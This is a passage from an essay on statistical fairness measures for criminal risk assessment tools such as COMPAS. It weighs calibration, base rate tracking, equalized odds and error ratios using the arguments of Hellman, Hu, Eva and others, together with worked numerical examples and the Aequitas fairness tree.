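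Lippert-Rasmussen considers whether sentencing is different because courts use a formula, harm people instead of benefiting them, rely on records that defendants did not volunteer, or act for the state. He doubts that any of these differences matters. For instance, if a computer and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange to call only the computer's verdicts biased. He assumes that the burden of proof is on those who think the two cases differ, and admits that this leaves his argument inconclusive.

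Lippert-Rasmussen then turns Long's argument against calibration. An unqualified man who was rejected would have had the same 10 percent chance of passing if he had been an unqualified woman. He therefore has no reason to wish he were one, though he might complain that a larger share of the women who passed were unqualified. The two arguments are similar but support opposite standards because Lippert-Rasmussen keeps the man's lack of qualifications the same, whereas Long's defence of calibration depends on keeping a person's risk the same.

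The weakest point is the step from hiring to sentencing, because the hiring case has a special feature. To make its approval as reliable for women as for men while still passing 18 qualified women, the committee could pass only about 4 of the 480 unqualified women instead of 48. That would require much better evidence. Without it, the committee would have to make its approval more reliable by holding women to a stricter standard because they were women, which many people would find worse than poor calibration.

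Hedden discusses a similar conflict. If the coins had no labels, and every coin in room A had a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30 percent chance, a predictor could be calibrated for both rooms only by using the room. He is inclined to keep calibration and allow the predictor to use the room. The hiring case makes that choice harder to accept. But COMPAS came fairly close to calibration by race in Broward without using race, so the county did not face the conflict. The hiring case gives a county good reason not to pursue calibration regardless of what it requires, but little reason to give it up when it can be achieved without unequal treatment.

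Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a lack of calibration is unfair unless it reflects different base rates, but he does not recommend that judges adjust their use of COMPAS. In a later version of the argument, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he is confident that our views about algorithms and hiring should be consistent but less sure which should change. He adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness. Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (2022) describes one case in which a lack of calibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not, depending on how the scores affect people's welfare.

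### Should average scores follow base rates?

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a different standard, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. If one group's reoffending rate is 12 percentage points higher than another's, its average predicted risk should also be 12 points higher.

The weaker form of calibration requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so the groups' average scores can differ by much more than their base rates. Suppose that in both groups, 55 percent of people with a score of 90 reoffend, as do 45 percent of people with a score of 10. In group D, four-fifths of people score 90 and the rest score 10, while in group E the shares are reversed. The base rates are then 53 percent in D and 47 percent in E, but the average scores are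 74 and 26. The tool fails Eva's standard because it turns a 6-point difference in base rates into a 48-point difference in average scores, even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

COMPAS scores are ranks, so it is not obvious how to compare their average with a base rate. *Reevaluating COMPAS* presents four ways of measuring the tool against Eva's standard. In Broward, the share of defendants labeled higher-risk was 24 points higher among Black defendants than among white defendants, while the base rate was only 12 points higher. This alone does not show that the scores exaggerate the difference between the groups. In groups A and B, a perfectly accurate score with a cut-off of 50 percent turns a 12-point difference in base rates into a 30-point difference in labels.

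Eva also argues that fairness does not require calibration. Hu (2024) describes and criticises this argument in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. In the argument's example, an insurer predicts accidents from drivers' credit scores, and the four groups are the same size.

| | Actual accident rate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
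| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

A predicted risk of 5 percent overstates the danger more for old drivers, while one of 10 percent overstates it more for young drivers. These differences cancel out. Young and old drivers have the same average accident rate and the same average prediction, so Eva sees no unfairness to either age group as a whole.

Eva's argument assumes that unfairness to some members of a group can make up for favours to others, which Hu finds unappealing. An old driver with good credit pays too much compared with a young driver with the same prediction, and giving old drivers with bad credit a better deal does little for him. Hu also thinks the tool is unfair to the young, because credit scores don't show how young drivers differ from each other. This objection is persuasive if fairness is owed to individuals, but it has less force against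 Eva's narrower claim about groups. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) has since considered how his standard relates to fairness towards individuals.

A very crude score can also satisfy base rate tracking, Eva's standard. Suppose Broward gave every Black defendant a score of 51 percent and every white defendant 39 percent, their groups' base rates. These scores would satisfy both base rate tracking and strict calibration. With a cut-off of 50 percent, judges would detain every Black defendant and release every white one, so the false-positive rate would be 100 percent for Black defendants and zero for white defendants. Long and Hedden can reject such a score on other grounds, because it is needlessly inaccurate or uses race.

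Eva's standard also requires scores to reflect any real difference in risk between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that fairness always requires this. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people see equal screening as the fair policy.

Replacing calibration with base rate tracking does not resolve the conflict with equal error rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that strict calibration implies base rate tracking but not the reverse, and proves that even this weaker standard conflicts with equalized odds. Suppose people who do not reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people who do reoffend have the same average score, y, in both groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score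 of x + p(y − x), so the groups' averages differ by (y − x) times the difference between their base rates. Base rate tracking requires the difference in averages to equal the difference in base rates. Unless the base rates are equal, y − x must therefore be 100 percent, which means perfect prediction.

Some weaker versions of calibration avoid the conflict with equalized odds. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define one, called spanning, that can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. This removes a mathematical obstacle to demanding both, but it gives no reason to think that fairness requires either.

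### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

The usual argument for calibration is that it makes a score mean the same thing for every group. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Her example is a tool that gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups. The table shows how likely people in each group are to have the predicted outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
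|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The tool is calibrated by race, since the average risk is 80 percent for both Black and white people. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, because the average risk is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. Her risk is 80 percent if we consider only her race, 67.5 percent if we consider only her sex, and 70 percent if we use everything in the table.

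Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these figures the reference class problem. A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group for judging her. That it is the right group is an undefended premise of the usual argument. Calibration within every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve that. With any other tool, the people it got wrong would form a group, and the scores in that group would be badly miscalibrated.

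This can happen with real tools. Castro points out that women reoffend less often than men in some places, so a tool that ignores sex overestimates women's risk there. The tool could still be calibrated by race.

Calibration by race could be defended on the more modest ground that a judge who knows only the score has no reason to adjust it for race. But in Hu's table, a judge who also knows the person's sex does have a reason. A score of 8 means a 70 percent risk for a Black woman and 65 percent for a white woman, but 90 percent for a Black man and 95 percent for a white man.

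Hu considers another reply, that calibration protects people from being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group, which is the kind of unfairness Hedden has in mind. She answers that a tool combines many facts about a person and does not first treat her as white or as a woman. If Emily's score is wrong, we cannot conclude from calibration figures alone that it is wrong because of her race or sex; we would need further evidence about how the tool works.

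The objection seriously weakens the claim that calibration ensures a consistent reading of each person's score, but it does not affect Hedden's argument against the other standards. In the coin case, the label states the person's actual chance, so considering them as a member of another group would not change it, and the reference class problem does not arise. Hu's argument does not favour equal error rates either. A false-positive rate for Black defendants also averages over men and women, young and old, and she thinks the same problem affects every group measure that is supposed to show something about fairness to individuals. She leaves open whether calibration could be justified in another way, for instance as a tool for finding other kinds of unfairness. Statisticians can also calibrate a score within many overlapping groups at once. This makes it more accurate for many people, but it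 will always be miscalibrated for some groups.

### The evidence that poor people lack

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gray Grant defends equalized odds by pointing out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighbourhood, for example, predicts reoffending, so a poor person who is in fact unlikely to reoffend will find it hard to show that he differs from others in his group. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness.

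In a hypothetical example, a tool looks only at whether people have a steady job and labels those without one higher-risk. In both a richer and a poorer district, 20 percent of people with a steady job reoffend, compared with 60 percent of people without one.

| | Richer district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| People with a steady job | 80 | 40 |
| People without one | 20 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 72 | 56 |
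| Of these, people without a steady job | 8 | 24 |
| False-positive rate | 11% | 43% |

The score is calibrated and does not take into account where people live. Yet among those who do not reoffend, people in the poorer district are almost four times as likely to lack the one piece of evidence that would clear them. This inequality is absent from Hedden's rooms, because everyone there has a labeled coin and the label is the best possible evidence. Grant's argument therefore gives a reason why unequal false-positive rates might matter for poor defendants even if they do not matter in Hedden's coin example.

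Long can reply that the tool treats everyone without a job alike, and that each has a 60 percent risk in either district. Grant's argument also needs the premise that a court owes people a roughly equal chance to show that they are safe, at least when injustice explains why some cannot. It is reasonable to expect this from a state that helped cause the disadvantage, but it is less clear that equal error rates are the right remedy. A county could equalise the false-positive rates by releasing some people without jobs from the poorer district, but it would not know which of them were harmless. The eight harmless people without jobs in the richer district also lack evidence that they are safe, and a higher cut-off for the poorer district would not help them.

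Better evidence would address the complaint more directly. If the tool also counted unpaid care for relatives, say, or several years without an arrest, some of the 24 could show that they were safe. The false-positive rate would then help identify whose evidence the tool was missing, even if equalising it was not the goal.

### Comparing people who match

Another proposal tries to keep both equalized odds and predictive parity by changing whom we compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beigang suggests pairing people from the two groups who are alike in every respect except, for example, race, and then asking whether both standards hold among them.

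Group A has 50 people at 70 percent risk and 50 at 30 percent, while group B has 20 and 80. Their false-positive rates are 30 and 10 percent, respectively. This gap disappears if we match the groups by risk, taking 20 people at the higher risk and 50 at the lower risk from each. Both sets of 70 people then have a false-positive rate of 15 percent, a false-negative rate of 52 percent and a positive predictive value of 70 percent.

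Beigang's approach assumes that we know what to match on. If we match people on everything the tool uses, and race is not among its inputs, matched people get the same score. Error rates can then differ between the matched groups only if the groups reoffend at different rates. This makes the test much closer to calibration than to the standard ProPublica used, because it measures whether the same information predicts equally well for both groups.

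Matching people on fewer characteristics would make a difference more likely to appear but harder to interpret. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's matched comparison, for instance, lacked the COMPAS questionnaire answers, so nobody can tell how much of the gap they found would remain among people who really were alike.

Matching people on traits such as earlier arrests can also remove part of the disparity they are complaining about. If police arrest Black men more often for the same conduct, a Black man with three earlier arrests may have offended less than a white man with three. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether race or sex can be separated from such traits at all. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an algorithm learns that people who studied mathematics make good programmers. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in a society,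 then comparing men and women who all studied mathematics does not isolate the effect of sex. The philosopher Weinberger disagrees and argues that researchers can still study the effects of signals of race or sex, such as a name on an application.

Matching gives a clear answer about coins or invented groups, but for defendants somebody must first decide which differences between them may count against them. This is a problem for Beigang regardless of what race is. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) finds a related difficulty with a principle of equal protection, which avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates but conflicts with moral intuitions when, for example, group membership influences the features that a tool uses. The paper therefore proposes to judge how a tool distributes the risk of error by looking at causes.

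### Unequal rates as a warning sign

Opponents of requiring equal error rates still see some value in them. Fleisher, in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that meeting a statistical standard is evidence of fairness and failing it is evidence of unfairness, although there are counterexamples to the claim that any of the standards is strictly necessary or sufficient. Deborah Hellman takes a similar view of the error ratio. Hedden allows that unequal rates might be a sign that a tool relies on group membership or on stand-ins for it.

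Long adds that a high false-positive rate can matter because of its effects. If many members of a community are already in jail needlessly, each further detention may do more harm than the last. Employers or neighbours might also notice how often people from a group are labelled dangerous and draw harmful conclusions about all of them. In either case, Long thinks the extra harm could justify a higher cut-off for that group.

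A gap in error rates is weaker evidence of a fault in the tool or its data when differences in risk between the groups could also explain it. Hedden notes that his two rooms are unusual because their risks are spread very differently even though their base rates are equal. He expects real groups with equal base rates to have at least similar spreads of risk. Unequal error rates between two such groups would therefore be a good reason to look for a fault. In Broward, both the base rates and the spread of scores differed, so even an accurate score would be expected to produce a gap in the direction that ProPublica found.

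## Does the balance of errors reveal unequal concern?

In Broward, COMPAS made 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants, but only 0.76 among white defendants. Most of its errors about Black defendants therefore overestimated their risk, while most of its errors about white defendants underestimated it. Some lawyers and philosophers consider this balance better evidence of unequal concern than either error rate alone. If a county accepts more needless detentions to avoid missing one Black reoffender than to avoid missing one white reoffender, it seems to care less about the liberty of Black defendants.

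### Two ways to calculate the ratio

The ratio can compare numbers of people or error rates, and the results differ:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of false positives / number of false negatives | 805 / 532 = 1.5 | 349 / 461 = 0.76 |
| False-positive rate / false-negative rate | 44.9 / 28.0 = 1.6 | 23.5 / 47.7 = 0.49 |

Each group's ratio in the second row is its ratio in the first row multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. This factor is 1.06 for Black defendants, so their ratio barely changes, but it is 0.65 for white defendants. The gap between the groups therefore grows from twofold in the first row to more than threefold in the second.

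In Broward, both methods show a gap in the same direction, but in other cases one method can show a gap when the other shows none. Berk and colleagues give an invented example of a tool that predicts who will fail on parole. The last column shows the tool after they adjusted it for men.

| | Women | Men | Men, adjusted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who fail / succeed | 500 / 500 | 1,000 / 500 | 1,000 / 500 |
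| False positives | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| False negatives | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Ratio of numbers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ratio of rates | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the original tool, women and men have equal ratios of rates but unequal ratios of numbers. The adjustment reverses this.

Berk and colleagues calculate the ratio of false positives to false negatives from numbers of people, and use the term "treatment equality" when this ratio is the same in both groups. They chose the word "treatment" because an agency can adjust the ratio to serve other aims. For example, it might count a false negative as a worse mistake for men than for women in order to equalise the error rates, and so treat men and women differently. This explains the name but does not show that fairness requires equal ratios. *Model Monitoring in the Absence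 of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that the definition comes without any principle or value it is meant to serve.

Berk and colleagues also read the original figures for men as meaning that a false positive is twice as costly for men. But nobody in the example has changed their mind about costs, and the first two columns differ only in that more of the men fail. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* avoids this problem with a requirement called "cost ratio parity", which says that the relative costs of the two errors must be the same for every group. Those costs are a policy choice built into the tool, so they don't have to be inferred from the numbers of errors it produces.

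Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defines "error ratio parity" using the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, although she often writes of the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Her model is Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty persons to one innocent, which compares numbers of people, not rates.

### Hellman's argument from belief to action

Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, begins by asking what predictive parity is good for. Suppose a positive result on a medical test is right about 75 percent of the time in each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues. Predictive parity then helps a doctor know what to believe, because even without knowing a patient's group, the doctor can be about 75 percent confident that a patient with a positive result is ill.

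The right decision depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on what one believes. In one of Hellman's examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The baby almost certainly does not have rabies, but the doctor recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

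Hellman then argues that fairness mostly concerns how we treat people, so predictive parity is a poor measure of it. She imagines an exam that reflects women's knowledge more accurately than men's. We cannot say whether the exam is unfair to men until we know whether it gives them grades that are too high or too low. A well-prepared man might complain that he cannot distinguish himself from men who know less and got the same grade. But if nobody reading the grades knows the students' sex, a well-prepared woman cannot distinguish herself from those men either. Hellman concludes that both are objecting that the exam is not the best available, rather than to how one sex fares against the other.

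Airport security searches people on slight suspicion because missing a terrorist would be much worse than searching a harmless traveller. Criminal courts require much stronger evidence because they treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. Hellman thinks such a rule can be stated either as a required level of confidence or as a ratio between the two errors. If a court convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, everyone would call it discrimination. She thinks the same of a court that applied Blackstone's ratio, which prefers letting ten guilty people go free to punishing one innocent person, only to white defendants.

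The distinction between belief and action is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Hellman draws. A decision requires both an estimate of risk and a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. In Long's example of a miscalibrated score, judges who detain everyone with an 8 treat the two groups differently, however bad they think each error is. Predictive parity can therefore matter to action too. Hellman accepts that a lack of predictive parity might be unfair, depending on the direction of the inaccuracy.

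### One standard, different ratios

A court that applies the same standard of proof to two groups of defendants, and so cares equally about both, can still produce a different ratio of errors in each. Suppose it convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is above 91 percent, the cut-off that follows from taking Blackstone literally. If it tries 100 people who are each 95 percent likely to be guilty, it convicts them all, and about 5 are innocent. If the next 100 are each 85 percent likely to be guilty, it acquits them all, and about 85 guilty people go free.

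Hellman acknowledges that if the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would release far more of them than if the police arrested only people they had strong reason to suspect. The ratio should be the same only for people about whom the court has equally strong evidence, but a group's overall figures combine people with strong evidence against them and people with weak evidence.

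Groups A and B, with their calibrated scores of 70 and 30 percent, show the same thing for risk. One cut-off of 50 percent and one cost ratio apply to everybody:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 70% / 30% risk | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 |
| False positives | 15 | 6 |
| False negatives | 15 | 24 |
| Ratio of numbers | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of rates | 1 | 0.15 |

In each group, 30 percent of the people above the cut-off are false positives and 30 percent of those below it are false negatives. The ratio of the number of false positives to the number of false negatives therefore equals the number of people above the cut-off divided by the number below, which is 50/50 in group A and 20/80 in group B. This ratio reflects how risk is spread in each group, not what the county values.

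To give group B a ratio of 1 as well, the county would have to put the higher-risk label on 18 of the group's 80 people at 30 percent risk. Group B would then have 18.6 expected false positives and 18.6 expected false negatives. But the county would be treating people at the same risk differently because of their group, since everyone at 30 percent risk in group A would have the low-risk label.

Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor (2022) reach a similar result with an invented tool that predicts reoffending only from whether a defendant has a criminal record. In both groups, 80 percent of people with a record reoffend, compared with 20 percent of people without one. The first group has 1,000 people with a record and 500 without, and the second has 500 with a record and 1,000 without. Each label is right 80 percent of the time in both groups, yet the ratio of false positives to false negatives is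 2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

Such gaps occur outside small examples too. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that groups with different base rates must have different false-positive and false-negative rates under certain conditions. These include a form of calibration and the requirement that one group become steadily more common relative to the other as scores rise. Broward roughly fits this pattern, since white defendants cluster at the low scores and Black defendants are spread almost evenly. Gaps can also arise when base rates are equal. In Hedden's two rooms, half the people in each room get heads, but the ratios are 3 and 1.

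### Why Hellman still finds a gap suspicious

Because base rates affect the ratio, Hellman says that a gap in it suggests unfairness but is not unfair in itself. She keeps the measure because it shows how base rates affect people. When a difference between groups has such serious effects, a county has more reason to check whether the difference is real. Better data cost money, and she thinks a gap is a reason to spend it.

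Hellman's example of unreliable data comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the rule with statistics on drunk driving. Justice Brennan replied that the police may arrest reckless young men while escorting young women home. Hellman also worries that accurate data may record the effects of past injustice. Both worries apply mainly to groups that have suffered discrimination, so she would find a similar gap between the Greens and the Blues less troubling.

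This claim is modest and hard to deny, but it gives little reason to use the ratio. A county that already knows its base rates learns nothing new about the accuracy of its data by dividing one error by the other. The number of people who needlessly lost their liberty shows more directly what is at stake.

Hellman also answers Aziz Huq, who would judge a tool by its total effect on a minority community, including potential victims of crime. She returns to the exam and supposes that it gives many well-prepared men a C. Less-skilled men who never took it now face weaker competition for jobs, so men as a whole may lose little. Hellman says this benefit doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. The example refutes the view that one person's gain cancels another's complaint. But Huq can accept it and still hold that a county choosing a policy must consider everyone the policy affects.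 Hellman also assumes that the people scored have a complaint, which a gap in the ratio alone does not establish.

Her preferred remedy is a more accurate tool, which she expects to reduce both the errors and the gap between the ratios. Suppose better data allowed the county to sort people into risks of 90 and 10 percent without changing either group's base rate. Group A would have 5 errors of each kind. Group B would have 3.5 false positives and 6.5 false negatives, so its ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.54. If the two risks moved equally close to 100 and 0 percent, group B's ratio would approach 0.61, still short of group A's ratio of 1. Errors would be so rare by then that it would be strange to keep demanding equal ratios.

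### Concern as a matter of cut-offs

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, develop a fuller theory of unequal concern, in which fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for each group. They draw on the economist Gary Becker, who treated an employer's prejudice as a preference that affects hiring, and on the philosopher Peter Strawson, who described resentment as a response to a lack of goodwill. They argue that a decision-maker's attitudes to false positives and false negatives determine the cut-off, so unequal concern leads to different cut-offs for different groups.

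The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach that tests for unequal concern by comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. A difference between groups is treated as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which stands unless something rebuts it. The ratio appears to be the number of false positives divided by the number of false negatives.

The idea that unequal concern affects the balance of errors is more persuasive than the use of that balance as a test for unequal concern. Suppose an official thinks a needless detention and a missed offence are equally bad in group B, but gives the liberty of people in group A only half as much weight. The cut-off for detention is then 50 percent for group B and 33 percent for group A. If everyone has a risk of either 30 or 70 percent, the labels and errors are the same as they would be with a 50 percent cut-off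 for both groups, so the ratio of false positives to false negatives doesn't change. The official's lower concern for group A would still harm anyone in that group with a risk of 40 percent, because they would be detained when a person in group B with the same risk would not.

The ratio of false positives to false negatives can also fail to reveal neglect in another way. Group C, with half its people at 90 percent risk and half at 10 percent, has 5 false positives and 5 false negatives, while group A has 15 of each. Both have a ratio of 1. If group A's scores were less precise because the county had never bothered to keep proper files on its members, the county would clearly have failed to show them enough concern.

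A gap between racial groups' error ratios is weaker evidence of unequal concern the more likely it would be if the county cared equally about everyone. In Broward County, a gap was likely even with equal concern, so the presumption of unfairness is easy to rebut. Equal ratios would have been more surprising, and might have suggested that somebody had set different cut-offs by race.

### What would separate concern from base rates?

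If concern shows in the cut-off, we should examine the people close to it. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) proposes measuring prevalence at the threshold to find out how a system weighs errors for each group. For COMPAS, this means measuring the share of people scoring just above the cut-off who reoffend. If 50 percent of white defendants in that range reoffended but only 35 percent of Black defendants did, the label would apply to Black defendants at a lower risk of reoffending.

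In the Broward dispute, the closest evidence on whether Black and white defendants were labeled medium risk at the same likelihood of rearrest comes from Flores and colleagues. They reported that 56 percent of Black defendants and 53 percent of white defendants with that label were rearrested. These rates give no sign that Black defendants received the label at a lower risk, but the label covers three scores, so its overall rearrest rate is only a rough guide to the rate at the lowest score.

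*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) is about how to judge imbalances in error rates while allowing for different base rates, since an imbalance can come from how people use a score even when the score is sound. A simple version of this check uses ProPublica's counts to estimate how large a gap to expect. Across Black and white defendants together, 38 percent of higher-risk labels and 32 percent of low-risk labels proved wrong. The table shows what would have happened if these percentages had held in each group, with the number of people given each label unchanged.

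| False positives for each false negative | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| If each label had been equally reliable in both groups | 1.7 | 0.64 |

The actual gap is smaller than equally reliable labels would have produced. It arises because a much larger share of Black defendants received the higher-risk label, not because the label was wrong more often for them.

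Both checks use arrests to measure reoffending. Suppose police caught 90 percent of the Black defendants with a medium label who reoffended, but only 70 percent of the white ones, and arrested nobody by mistake. The true rates of reoffending would then be about 62 percent for Black defendants and 76 percent for white defendants, so the label would have been harsher on Black defendants after all. An official who kept the same cut-off despite good evidence of this might have shown less concern for Black defendants, but an official who had no way of knowing it would not have.

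Human decisions are harder to examine because nobody writes down the cut-off. *Fairness On The Ground* uses signal detection theory to study people who label cases by hand. This method from psychology separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence they want before saying yes.

Even proof that an official used the same risk cut-off for everyone would not show whether the official cared equally about everyone. Long argues that if a needless month in jail harms Black defendants more than others, an official with equal concern for everyone would require a higher risk before detaining Black defendants.

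An agency's response to a better tool may reveal more about unequal concern than the balance of errors does. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work in data science suggesting that a tool can sometimes reduce false positives without increasing false negatives. If a county learned of such a tool, could afford it, and refused it because those who would benefit were mostly Black, different base rates could not justify the refusal. Their own equalized odds model, however, avoided false positives only by adding false negatives.

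### When injustice caused the base rates

Suppose the arrest data are accurate and Black defendants in some county do reoffend more often, but only because the county gave them worse schools. Hellman argues that a tool which uses education to predict reoffending then compounds injustice, because it turns an earlier wrong into a reason for treating the same people badly again. Her other example is a parole board that holds people longer if they were abused as children, because such abuse makes them more likely to reoffend. The practice seems wrong even though the board makes no factual mistake.

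In later work described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman treats this as a moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a board might still have to hold a very dangerous man whose childhood explains his violence. The entry contrasts Hellman's view with that of Benjamin Eidelson, who objects to the harmful effects of inequality that follows racial lines. He judges the tool by whether using it makes that pattern worse.

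People whose risk was raised by injustice do have a complaint, but it is different from a complaint about unequal concern for errors. Of the 50 people in group A labelled higher-risk, 35 will reoffend and 15 will not. If bad schools raised the risk of all 50, the county compounds an injustice against all of them, including the 35 the tool was right about. A member of group B whose school was just as bad has the same complaint. This complaint does not depend on the ratio of false positives to false negatives, since the two groups' ratios would be 1 and 0.25 whether the schools had been good or bad.

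A county that took the complaint seriously would not end up with equal ratios either. Suppose bad schools explain why 30 of the 50 higher-risk people in group A are at 70 percent risk, and the county releases those 30 and helps them instead. Group A would then have 6 false positives and 36 false negatives, a ratio of 0.17, which is lower than group B's. Anyone who judged by the ratio alone would now suspect the county of caring too little about group B's liberty.

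In Babic and Johnson King's theory, history matters only as evidence of the attitudes of the person deciding. A judge who had nothing to do with the county's schools, and who applies one cut-off to everyone with equal regard, could be fair by their standard. But if the county knowingly left Black children in bad schools and, now that they are adults, detains them for the risk that resulted, its school budgets are good evidence that it cared less about them.

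## How should a measure be chosen?

Cheng, Ghani and Rodolfa (2023) write in *Fairness Tree Workshop* that people who build predictive tools often pick a fairness measure arbitrarily or calculate every measure they can. Researchers have proposed several more deliberate ways to choose, but these can lead to different conclusions about the same policy.

Suppose a county must decide whom to detain before trial. Group A has 50 people at 70 percent risk of reoffending and 50 at 30 percent, while group B has 20 and 80. The scores are accurate, and the county plans to detain everyone at 70 percent. Five ways of choosing would assess this plan as follows:

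| Basis for the choice | Question | Assessment of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The use of the score | Does the decision hurt or help people? | It hurts, so false positives matter. They are 30% of people who would not reoffend in group A and 10% in group B, but 30% of the people detained in both |
| Consequences | Does detention prevent more harm than it does? | The plan is right if the cut-off belongs between 30% and 70% |
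| The worst-off group | How common are errors in the group with the most? | No plan could do better, since 30% of decisions are wrong in both groups |
| Welfare | Would anyone rather be in the other group? | Before the decision, yes. Afterwards, no |
| The views of those affected | Which result do people prefer? | It depends on whom the county asks |

### Does the decision hurt or help?

Aequitas is a free software toolkit from the University of Chicago for checking whether a predictive model treats groups differently. Data scientists and policymakers who tried it before its release complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on choosing between them. The developers therefore worked with policymakers to design a decision tree (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018, *Aequitas*). In the tree, the choice of measure depends on whether an agency will act on the predictions and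 whether its action will hurt or help people. The agency should compare false positives between groups if its action hurts people, but false negatives matter more if it helps them, because people are then harmed by missing out on the help.

Detention hurts, so a county should look at false positives. But Saleiro and colleagues give two measures for this case. One is the false-positive rate, and the other is the false discovery rate, the share of people with the higher-risk label who do not reoffend. (Northpointe called this a target population error. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in this field.) Aequitas accepts a gap if the ratio between the groups' rates stays within a range that the user sets, such as 0.8 to 1.25. ProPublica's counts give these results:

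| Measure | Black rate ÷ white rate | Within 0.8 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.91 | No |
| False discovery rate | 0.91 | Yes |
| False-negative rate | 0.59 | No |
| False omission rate (share of people with the low-risk label who reoffend) | 1.21 | Yes |

Knowing that detention hurts people rules out the last two rows, but it isn't enough to settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, which was about the first two.

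The choice of measure was also difficult when Saleiro and colleagues audited a tool meant to help people. A large US city wanted to offer preventive support to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months, out of about 400,000 who had repeatedly come into contact with the justice system. The new model was correct for 73 percent of the people it selected, compared with 43 percent for the city's existing method, which counted past contacts, and an expected 4.4 percent for a random choice.

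Because the programme offered help, the researchers looked at false negatives. They ruled out the false-negative rate because the programme had only 150 places. At a base rate of 4.4 percent, about 17,600 people would reoffend, so even a perfect selection would miss more than 99 percent of them. The researchers instead compared false omission rates, which were 5.6 percent for Black people and 3.5 percent for white people, and treated the gap as a bias in the model.

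This conclusion is doubtful. When an agency selects almost nobody, the false omission rate is almost equal to the base rate. The published percentages imply that the data included about 90,000 Black people, so giving all 150 places to Black people who would otherwise reoffend would have lowered the group's false omission rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The gap therefore shows that the groups reoffended at different rates, and is almost no evidence of how the model chose between them.

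The answer also depends on who is using the tree. Cheng, in *What is the Fairness Tree?*, tells users of a later version to answer each question from their own perspective. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore organisation that promotes AI testing, asks users of its version whose impact they are more concerned about. In a workshop for policy analysts, *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023) gave the example of an administrator who looks at a programme's false-positive rate because they worry about wasting money on people who do not need help, while a person who might need help from the same programme looks at the false-negative rate.

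The same can happen with detention. A defendant will say that detention hurts people, while a shopkeeper who fears a robbery may say that it protects people and follow the other branch of the tree. Ghani and colleagues describe the tree as a starting point for a conversation between technical experts, policymakers and the people affected. It is useful for that because the defendant and the shopkeeper can use it to find where they disagree, but the county cannot use it to decide which of them to follow.

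### Weighing the consequences

Corbett-Davies and Goel would drop the requirement for equal error rates and choose the policy with the best results. The county would decide how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed offence, use that to work out the cut-off, and apply it to everyone. A difference between the groups' false-positive rates would not matter in itself.

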